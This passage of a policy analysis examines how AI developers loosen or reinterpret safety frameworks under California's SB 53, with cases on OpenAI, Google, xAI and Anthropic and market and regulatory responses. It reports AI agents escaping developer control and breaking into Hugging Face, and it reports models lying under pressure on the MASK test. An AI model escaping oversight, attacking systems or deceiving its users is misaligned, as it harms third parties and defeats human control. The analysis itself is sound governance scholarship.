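- It could treat a release as outside the framework by calling it an update to an old model.
- It could rely on vague terms. If it had promised "appropriate expert testing" from the start, it could have dropped the biologists without changing a word.

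In the earlier example, openly dropping the test under the duty had an expected cost of $133 million, more than the $125 million Halden stood to gain. Halden could instead read its promise narrowly, which involves no announcement. If outsiders are as likely to notice this as a silent edit, which Halden put at 60 percent, the expected cost is still $120 million, less than the gain. Halden would then reinterpret its promise and the biologists would stop testing, so the duty would have changed only how Halden dropped the test.

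The Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks violations of AI companies' safety policies, has accused OpenAI, xAI and Google of departing from frameworks they had not revised. Gallagher sets out the group's case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The group wants stricter rules, so it has an interest in finding violations. The companies' documents confirm the main facts about OpenAI and xAI, but the case against Google depends more on the group's account of what a spokesperson told it.

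### OpenAI and the word "ambiguous"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. In the accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated the model as its first with High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires several safeguards for a High cyber model, including safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning protection against a model that pursues its own aims while the company's staff are using it. This requirement has no further condition. In the next column, which describes the risks, OpenAI wrote that a model able to bypass its technical safeguards could undermine the company's control of all other risks "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a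 long series of actions without human direction.

OpenAI did not have these safeguards in place to the required standard. It had monitored internal use for five months, but only after the fact, and it conceded in the system card that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report. In a note, it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had.

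The Midas Project alleged that this violated SB 53. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, another advocacy group, who had read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and said that substitute tests and expert judgement, including that of its Safety Advisory Group, had shown no long-range autonomy. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

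OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text, since the phrase about autonomy appears right beside the requirement. But in an appendix to the framework, OpenAI already lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims it can use to show that its protection against misalignment is sufficient, and says that autonomy tests should support the claim. On the critics' reading, OpenAI could therefore still have used the model widely if it had shown that the model couldn't act alone for long, whereas on its own reading it didn't have to show anything until somebody found evidence of autonomy. This difference matters because OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy.

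The evidence OpenAI did have was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI wrote that its cyber tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI could not rule out danger from either the model's cyber skills or its autonomy, but it took the cautious view only of the cyber skills.

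OpenAI did publish its interpretation and a reason for it when it released the model, though in a note deep in a technical document. It promised to make the meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework, but the requirement's wording appears unchanged.

The same safeguards came up again in July, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that these models had apparently operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI was obliged to apply the safeguards even under its own interpretation.

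Critics also thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development, but Johnston acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute. A model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in the Hugging Face attack were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this. But it rated Astra as Critical in September, so it doesn't seem to have used the wording to avoid the label altogether.

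### Google and a model that might not have been new

On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning mode for Gemini 3. According to Gallagher, the updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, Google's announcement of the update, also reports gold-medal results on the written part of the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad.

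Gallagher quotes Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), then in force, as requiring new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. After a further question, Google said that it had run additional safety evaluations and that these supported the decision to release the model.

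Seven days after the Deep Think update, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate model card (a short report on a model's abilities and safety) for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, supports the inference by describing Gemini 3.1 Pro as the basis of Deep Think's recent gains. If the inference is right, Google's first answer was wrong. Even if it is not, the commitment could still apply because, as Gallagher quotes it, it depends on how much performance improves, and a better reasoning mode can greatly improve an old model's performance.

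Google's second answer is a better defence. If it ran the additional evaluations before the launch, it may have met all the framework's requirements without publishing the results. A large gain on abstract puzzles also doesn't necessarily mean a large gain in dangerous skills, although strong results in chemistry are a reason to check. Google was more open about earlier versions. It published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* for one, and Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that safety testers would get the original Gemini 3 version before subscribers did.

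### xAI and a limit of one in two

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated August 20 of that year, contains a clear numerical limit. To be fit for deployment, a system must have a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. In one MASK question, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers then ask the model the same thing neutrally, and count a lie if the two answers conflict.

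Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. xAI released the model anyway, without mentioning the limit. It wrote that the result did not raise serious concerns because the model was for coding and the company did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. It also considered the overall risk low because the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4.

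Elsewhere in the same model card, xAI wrote that it ran the usual safety tests because people could use the model as a general-purpose chatbot, but it then discounted the honesty result, saying that few people would use the model that way. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from AI Lab Watch, points out that the limit has no exception for a model's purpose or capabilities. Gallagher adds that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when the model acts on its own, as coding agents do.

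The Information reported the breach in late September, just after California's governor signed SB 53. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, told the publication that xAI was violating its policy "and trying to do so quietly". xAI had published the score, but readers had to know the limit to recognize the breach.

In effect, xAI treated a coding model as outside the limit, but never argued that the wording allowed this. Gallagher classes the case as ignoring the rules. The breach may not have reduced safety much, since AI Lab Watch also argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. That would have been a respectable reason to change the limit openly.

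### From a number to "acceptable"

Unlike the other two companies, xAI later repeated its disputed limit in a document written to comply with SB 53. It published that document, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), at the end of December. From January 1, 2026, another release like Grok Code Fast 1 could therefore have been illegal.

xAI's other models all scored below 50 percent, some only slightly. The figures for Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 come from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), and the one for Grok 4 Fast comes from Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*. The one for Grok 4.1 Thinking comes from Gallagher, who calls it an honesty rate but evidently means a dishonesty rate.

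| Model | Dishonesty rate on MASK |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 27%, on a modified version of the test |
| Grok 4.20, several agents | Not reported |

The last two rows show how a developer can keep a limit while changing what is measured against it. xAI did not explain how it modified the test for Grok 4.20, so outsiders can't tell whether the model's 27 percent score is comparable with earlier ones. xAI also gave no score for the mode that runs several copies of the model together, saying the test's instructions would interfere with those of the individual agents. That is a reasonable technical explanation, but xAI still deployed the mode without a score to compare with its limit.

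On June 30, 2026, xAI dropped the numerical limit from its rules for deciding whether to release a model. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) now commits the company to release a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable", with no number attached. xAI also dropped its limit of one in 20 on how often its models may answer restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The new version is stricter in other ways. For example, xAI now aims to protect its models from state-sponsored attackers, whereas the old version mentioned only non-state ones.

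Replacing both numbers with "acceptable" looks like a material modification, so the justification duty should apply. In its new rules for accepting risk, xAI does not mention the old limits or explain why it dropped them. It may have published a justification elsewhere, since the act doesn't require the framework to include one.

Even if a developer had to give a good justification for moving to vague terms, it would have to do so only once. If a future model scores 71.9 percent and xAI finds the risk acceptable, xAI won't need to revise anything. A developer that expects to loosen several precise commitments over the years can avoid several explanations by moving to vague terms now. One that starts with vague terms may never have to explain a change. Gallagher calls the separate framework that Anthropic wrote for SB 53 "vague and discretionary".

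### Whether the justification duty is responsible

The three cases show that developers can depart from a framework, or at least from a natural reading of it, without revising it, but not that the justification duty led them to do so. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a month before SB 53 became law and four months before it took effect. OpenAI wrote its disputed wording in April 2025, when no such duty existed.

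OpenAI's conduct counts somewhat against the theory. A company that wanted to avoid explaining itself would have been unlikely to publish a note about its interpretation. Once OpenAI had written the note, it could have changed the framework to match with little extra effort. It may have originally meant what it now says it meant. It may also have preferred the word "ambiguous" because a revision would have suggested that the old text required more.

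xAI's move to vaguer terms has other plausible causes too. In the new framework, the company cites the EU's Code of Practice for some of its terms and its main risk categories, and much of the rewrite seems designed to fit that code. SB 53's duty to follow one's own framework is another candidate. Once a broken limit can lead to a lawsuit, a company has a reason to remove the number, while the duty to justify the removal is, if anything, a reason to keep it.

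Comparing the number of disputes before and after January 2026 over whether developers departed from their commitments would not show whether developers had begun reading those commitments narrowly to avoid publishing revisions. Watchdogs have more reason to search for departures now that some may be illegal, so reported cases could rise even if developers behaved as before. Internal messages would be much better evidence if they showed that staff chose a narrow reading because a revision would attract attention.

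### Why an open revision is legally safer

A developer complies with SB 53 if it openly revises its framework and honestly explains why. If it instead keeps the old text and reads it narrowly, a court might reject that reading. The developer would then have failed to follow its own framework, even if it was sincere, because the act's good-faith exemption covers statements and not compliance. Johnston made a similar point about OpenAI, saying that SB 53 allows changing a plan as needed, "but not violating or lying about it".

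A developer that treats a model as outside its framework runs the same risk. If it wrongly describes a new model as an old one, it could also breach SB 53's duty to publish a report on each new model. If it repeats that description in public, it may be making a misleading statement about its compliance.

These risks exist only if the disputed promise is in the statutory framework. The Preparedness Framework may not have been OpenAI's statutory framework in February 2026, and OpenAI would probably not breach the duty to comply by reading it narrowly today.

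Using vague terms is the safest of the three routes because a developer can hardly violate a promise to do what it finds appropriate. The law would prohibit a completely empty framework but not necessarily a vague one.

How much the law deters Halden from departing from its promise depends on how clearly the promise is worded. Reinterpreting the promise had an expected cost of $120 million and would bring in $125 million. If the wording were so clear that Halden would certainly lose in court once outsiders noticed the departure, a loss costing about $8 million would be enough to make it unprofitable. If the wording were ambiguous and Halden expected to lose one case in four, a loss would have to cost about $33 million. Both amounts are well above the maximum fine for one violation, so most of the deterrent would again have to come from damage to Halden's reputation.

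A legislature could narrow the gap between the two kinds of loosening by counting a new interpretation as a modification. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to publish its reading of the autonomy condition as a change to its framework, with a justification, where people who follow the framework would see it. The rule would not address vague terms, which let a developer change its practice without announcing a new interpretation.

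## What loosening has cost developers

In the invented Halden case, the company expected to lose $200 million if outsiders noticed that it had dropped its biologists' test. Nobody has a figure like that for a real developer. The lawsuits, subpoenas and best-known resignations of 2026 followed security incidents or broader fears about AI, and comparable reactions to published changes in safety frameworks are hard to find. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which removed its pause commitment on February 24, 2026, the most prominent loosening so far.

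### Customers and the public

Anthropic's revenue rose sharply after the change. It was $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company expected $10.9 billion in the second, according to *Anthropic files to go public*. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That was about twelve times the $1.4 billion Fortune reported for the same quarter a year earlier.

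That rules out a mass departure of customers but not a smaller loss, because nobody knows what Anthropic would have earned if it had kept its promise. If the change reduced third-quarter sales by 2 percent, revenue without it would have been about $17.35 billion, and growth over the previous quarter about 50 percent instead of 47. No outsider could detect such a small difference when revenue is growing this fast. Yet the lost sales, about $350 million in one quarter, would exceed everything Halden stood to lose.

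Growth did slow in the third quarter, after revenue had more than doubled in the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to the products. Users disliked several of Anthropic's models, another had problems with data retention, and OpenAI had released an impressive competitor. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak in those months. None of these explanations involves the pause commitment, and angry customers would probably have left before the third quarter. But a business with an annual contract might not leave until the contract ends, so a delayed effect is possible.

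Most customers probably had little reason to react. Much of Anthropic's growth came from businesses and programmers using its coding tools, and people who choose a model for its coding ability may never have heard of the promise to pause. Customers who did care about the promise had few better alternatives. In July 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that each of the three leading developers had retreated from its own commitments or worked around them.

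#### The dispute with the Pentagon

Any attempt to measure customers' reaction must also account for other events that week. Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Defense Department, which wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because this could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department designated the company a national security risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's risk factors include the end of humanity*).

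Far more people probably heard about the dispute than about a revision to a long policy document. The dispute could also have both lost and gained Anthropic customers. Federal agencies had to leave, and contractors may have worried about their own government work, while other people may have chosen Anthropic because it stood firm. We can't infer much about the effect of the pause commitment from a company's decision to start or cancel a subscription in March unless somebody asked the company why.

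Anthropic seems unlikely to have dropped the commitment mainly to placate the Pentagon, though the timing also raises that suspicion. The two sides were arguing about how the government could use existing models, which the pause commitment did not cover, and employees had seen drafts of the new policy since about late November.

The confusion continued after February. In June, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most powerful class of models. In August, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic over the Pentagon's designation, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech, but a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned in its filing for investors that the dispute might lead customers to delay or forgo purchases,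 or to demand extra contractual protections.

Anthropic's restrictions on military use are not part of its safety framework, but they are public limits that the company refused to relax under pressure. As a result, it lost federal business and had to fight the government in court. But no lost contract can be traced to the company's biggest loosening of its safety commitments. Executives who compare the two cases may conclude that refusing to loosen a commitment costs more than loosening it, at least when the government is asking for the change.

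#### What better evidence would look like

There appears to be no public poll on whether people trust Anthropic less because it dropped the commitment. People are uneasy about AI in general. Gizmodo's *Anthropic is reportedly being upfront with would-be investors about AI backlash* relays a CNBC report that Anthropic planned to list the public's hostility to AI and data centres as a key risk in its prospectus. But hostility towards the whole industry doesn't deter a company from loosening its framework unless people blame that company more than its rivals.

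Contracts could provide better evidence. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises companies that buy AI to negotiate for notice of material changes to promised protections, a right to have the problem fixed and, where feasible, a right to end the contract. If such terms became common, a developer that loosened its framework could lose sales, and researchers could count the customers who left. The terms would also bring the justification to customers who have a reason to read it. A hospital might not care about a promise to pause training, but it would probably want to know if a supplier weakened its protection against hackers.

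### Investors

Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion on February 12, twelve days before the revision. On May 28, it announced another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. These figures come from Tech Trenches' blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, which argues that the safety commitment did not last once it became a disadvantage. Without the new money, the May valuation was about 2.4 times the February one.

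So the loosening did not stop Anthropic from raising money. The higher valuation doesn't show that investors liked the change, because the company's revenue was more than doubling at the time, and that growth alone would explain much of the increase. An investor who thought the revision had reduced Anthropic's value by 1 percent would still have wanted to invest.

Shareholders in a listed company can sell their shares or propose resolutions, as they did after FedEx and Kraft Heinz missed their climate targets. Anthropic's shares were not publicly traded, so the announcement could not move a daily share price. No shareholder resolution about the change appears to be on record.

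The planned listing will only partly change this. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which the founders' company will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. The founders could defeat an ordinary resolution demanding a stricter framework even if every other shareholder supported it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that also has a role in the safety policy, will generally elect a majority of the board. The Trust might object to a loosening, but outside shareholders would find it hard to hold the Trust to its terms. Sharma points out that to enforce the trust agreement, a group of them would need to hold at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year and keep that share until the litigation ended.

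Shareholders could still sell. Researchers could also use a share price to measure investors' reactions to later revisions of Anthropic's safety commitments, as long as Anthropic didn't publish the revisions in the same week as its financial results or a court ruling.

#### What Anthropic told investors

A company that files to sell shares must list the risks to its business. If Anthropic expected loosening its safety policy to hurt its business, that list would be a natural place to say so. The closest warning described in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) is that models may develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. Anthropic wrote that this could make "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" more likely.

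That is a warning about falling behind on safety, whether or not the written policy changes. No public report appears to show that Anthropic named a change to the policy itself as a risk, even though it devoted more than 90 pages to risks. Rijo reports that Anthropic added text on AI safety when it amended the filing on November 2, but no report seems to connect that text to the February revision.

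According to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), however, Anthropic did warn of the opposite risk, that its position on AI safety could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". After a close reading of the October filing, Mowshowitz thought the company was downplaying both this risk and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

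Lawyers list almost every conceivable risk in these documents, so one warning is weak evidence. Still, if Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic expected investors to worry more about too much caution than too little. Such investors would reward some loosenings, and a public justification would just inform them of changes they welcome.

#### The price of waiting

Sharma asks how a company would cope with a safety delay that made it miss its revenue target. He suggests that before a board approves a launch, it should have the chief financial officer work out how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customer obligations and pay.

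Developers now stand to lose very large sums by delaying a model. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion a quarter by 5 percent, the company would forgo about $850 million by delaying it for a quarter, nearly seven times the $125 million that Halden stood to gain. It would also still have to pay for the computing power it had reserved, and Rijo puts its total computing commitments at $895.4 billion. For waiting to be worthwhile, the reaction to a loosening has to be severe enough to outweigh these losses. Sharma would have companies set money aside for delays in advance, which would make a promise easier to keep but wouldn't add to the embarrassment of breaking it.

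He also wants any executive who overrides a pause to record the reasons before the release. In his words, "The CEO should not be able to proceed first and explain later." SB 53 allows a developer to explain its decision after acting on it.

Some disputed evidence suggests that preparing for a listing puts pressure on safety work elsewhere. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and had called this streamlining before a share sale. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Even if the report was right, it describes a staff reorganisation rather than a revision of a safety framework.

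### Staff

When a developer breaks its safety promises, the employees most likely to leave are probably those who joined because of those promises. Two well-known departures in autumn 2026 don't clearly fit that pattern.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes him as accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and of "gambling with our lives". In the quoted statement, he does not mention the removal of the pause commitment about seven months earlier.

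The old policy would have required Anthropic to pause in some of the circumstances Coxon feared, so he may well have thought the revision made things worse. But a researcher who believes a company should not be racing to build superintelligence has a reason to resign whatever its framework contains.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. According to Digital Market Reports, a trade publication, he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when needed. The report does not link his criticism to a revision of the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI had not published a new version of that framework since April 2025.

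Anthropic's reply to Coxon is more informative than the resignation. According to City AM, the company cited in its defense its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the newspaper described as setting out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. By then, the policy required Anthropic to delay a model only in narrow circumstances. A developer that can loosen its policy and still cite it as evidence of caution keeps much of the reputational benefit of the original promise.

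Employees who disagree do not always leave, either. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon's comments and put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He thought the risk from current models was low, and he stayed. Some employees will have thought they could do more good inside the company, and those with shares also had a strong financial reason to stay until the listing.

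Public resignations are a poor measure of how staff reacted to the February revision. Employees saw the drafts early, so those who objected could argue, give up or leave before the public heard anything. Some candidates may also have turned down job offers, which the public wouldn't see. A useful study would compare how many safety researchers left, and how many candidates declined offers, in the months before and after staff first saw the drafts. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published these figures.

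If employees objected together, they would have more influence than most outsiders. Anthropic lists the loss of key staff among its risks, and it plans to give employees a special class of shares with voting rights on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Employees could use that power to protect a safety commitment or to help remove one.

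### Regulators

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The suit is the most serious legal action so far over a frontier developer's safety practices in California, which passed SB 53, but no claim based on a framework revision or its justification is publicly known.

The suit centres on July's break-in at Hugging Face, in which about 700 AI agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance rules. He alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging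 Face hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

Bonta contrasts what OpenAI promised with what he says it did. A developer is most exposed to such a claim if it leaves an ambitious promise on its website and fails to live up to it. It can reduce the risk by improving its conduct or by honestly weakening the promise, so a lawsuit like this gives developers a reason to follow their frameworks but also a reason to promise less in them.

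The penalties could be much larger than those in SB 53. Bonta is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, plus any profits from the alleged conduct. A defendant would need 400 violations to owe $1 million, SB 53's maximum for one violation. But if a court found 100,000 violations, for example by counting each misled customer separately, each defendant would owe $250 million.

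The Unfair Competition Law also applies beyond the document a developer designates under SB 53. In principle, the Attorney General could use it against a misleading explanation for a change to a voluntary policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Bonta has not publicly done so, and an honest explanation would give him little basis for a case.

According to Xinhua, Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI told the public about only 27 incidents of agents escaping its control in tests but admitted more than 80 to investigators. If this is right, OpenAI's public posts covered at most about a third of the incidents. The investigators had the power to demand the rest, but nobody routinely uses such a power to check a developer's reasons for loosening its framework.

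SB 53 played little part in the official response to the break-in. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the incident did not meet the act's reporting threshold. The best-known attempt to have the act enforced over a framework remains the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which did not involve a revision to the framework.

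Federal and European regulators have also focused on incidents. In mid-October, the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The Next Web reported the same month that the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned formal investigations as soon as that month.

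Nothing public indicates that either inquiry relies on a change to a framework or on the reason for one. However, the American request for documents about safeguards could easily cover old and new versions. If investigators found internal messages that contradicted a published justification, the justification could become evidence of deception. That risk might make a company more careful about what it writes, and perhaps about whether to loosen a commitment, but no regulator has yet shown developers that it would use a justification this way.

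### Lawmakers and proposals for stricter laws

Past loosenings have had a more visible effect on the debate over new laws. The clearest example is *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in July 2026 as a Senate committee prepared to consider legislation. ARI wrote that each of the three leading developers had "walked back or worked around its own safety commitments" over the previous two years, and that no external standard had stopped them. It concluded that government should set mandatory standards rather than let developers write their own rules.

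ARI had wanted a legal minimum for safety since at least November 2025, and Anthropic's February loosening gave it a better argument for one. Critics could previously only warn that a company might drop its most important promise when the promise became inconvenient, and they can now cite Anthropic's revision as an example. Whether this has persuaded any legislators is unknown, and it does not appear to have decided any vote.

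OpenAI's own request for a stricter law had a different cause. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on August 21 the company asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI had once opposed the act, but changed course after its models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in did not trigger any duty to disclose, though OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. The company asked for monitoring and better cybersecurity during development, and its reported proposals would not affect how a developer revises its framework.

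The break-in also revived California's argument over SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill and the weaker SB 53 that followed it, told Pho that Governor Newsom had been wrong to veto SB 1047. Ziosi and colleagues also begin their November report with models that have broken into outside systems. They recommend that California improve its ability to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

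Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law that would let the government block risky training and would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. Mowshowitz had noted, based on the October filing, that Anthropic was willing to accept evaluators inside the company even if other developers did not, but wanted the rest of its plan for slowing AI development to apply to the whole industry.

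These proposals would affect a future loosening in very different ways:

| Proposal | Main additions | Effect when a developer loosens its framework |
|---|---|---|
| ARI, July | Government standards, independent checks, power to stop a deployment | Standards would still bind the developer |
| OpenAI, August | Monitoring and security for models in training | Little, since it concerns incidents |
| Sharma, October | Reasons for overriding a pause, recorded before release | The explanation would come before the action, though not necessarily in public |
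| Ziosi and colleagues, November | Better evaluation and more information about incidents | Outsiders could check some reasons more easily |
| Amodei, November | Risk assessments, outside testing, a required wait, power to block training | The legal limits would apply whatever the framework contained |

Of these proposals, only those from ARI and Amodei would set a substantive minimum for a developer's safety commitments. Sharma's would come closest to fixing the justification requirement itself, but he addresses it to company boards.

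ARI also wants Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passes a strong federal one. If Congress instead replaced them with a weak law, developers could stop being required to explain why they loosened a commitment, or to meet SB 53's other requirements.

### Whether the threat of a stricter law deters loosening

A developer might keep a promise because it fears that breaking it will lead to a law it likes even less than the promise. When Halden's explanation softened the reaction by 40 percent, dropping the biologists' test had an expected cost of $114 million, less than the $125 million gain. The risk of a stricter law could change Halden's decision. If the law would cost Halden $1 billion and dropping the test makes it 2 percentage points more likely, the expected cost rises by $20 million to $134 million, and Halden keeps the test. If the law becomes only 1 point more likely, the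 expected cost is $124 million and Halden drops the test.

So even a small political effect could change a close decision. But the company that loosens its framework would bear only part of the cost of a resulting law. If four rivals would also lose $1 billion each, making the law 2 percentage points more likely costs the five companies an expected $100 million in total, but Halden has reason to care only about its own $20 million. Each company would like the others to behave well enough that legislators see no need for the law.

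Security incidents further weaken the threat of legislation as a deterrent. Once legislators have seen AI agents break into another company, one more vague justification may hardly change the chance of a new law. A developer that expects strict rules anyway loses little by loosening its framework first, and might even prefer to do so before the rules make its current practices the minimum.

Some developers would lose nothing from a stricter law. Anthropic's official reason for dropping its pause commitment was that pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. A law that made everyone wait would remove that problem, so the company can consistently loosen its own promise while lobbying for a rule that binds the industry. Critics suspect a more self-interested motive. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established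 companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. If either explanation is right, the prospect of such a law would not have made Anthropic keep the commitment.

The threat also works only if legislators are willing to carry it out, and their record in 2026 is mixed. Illinois added yearly audits in July. But on March 27, a month after Anthropic removed the industry's best-known safety promise, Governor Hochul signed amendments that deleted New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases. The terms of the amendments may have been settled before February, but Anthropic's decision evidently did not persuade New York to keep the ban.
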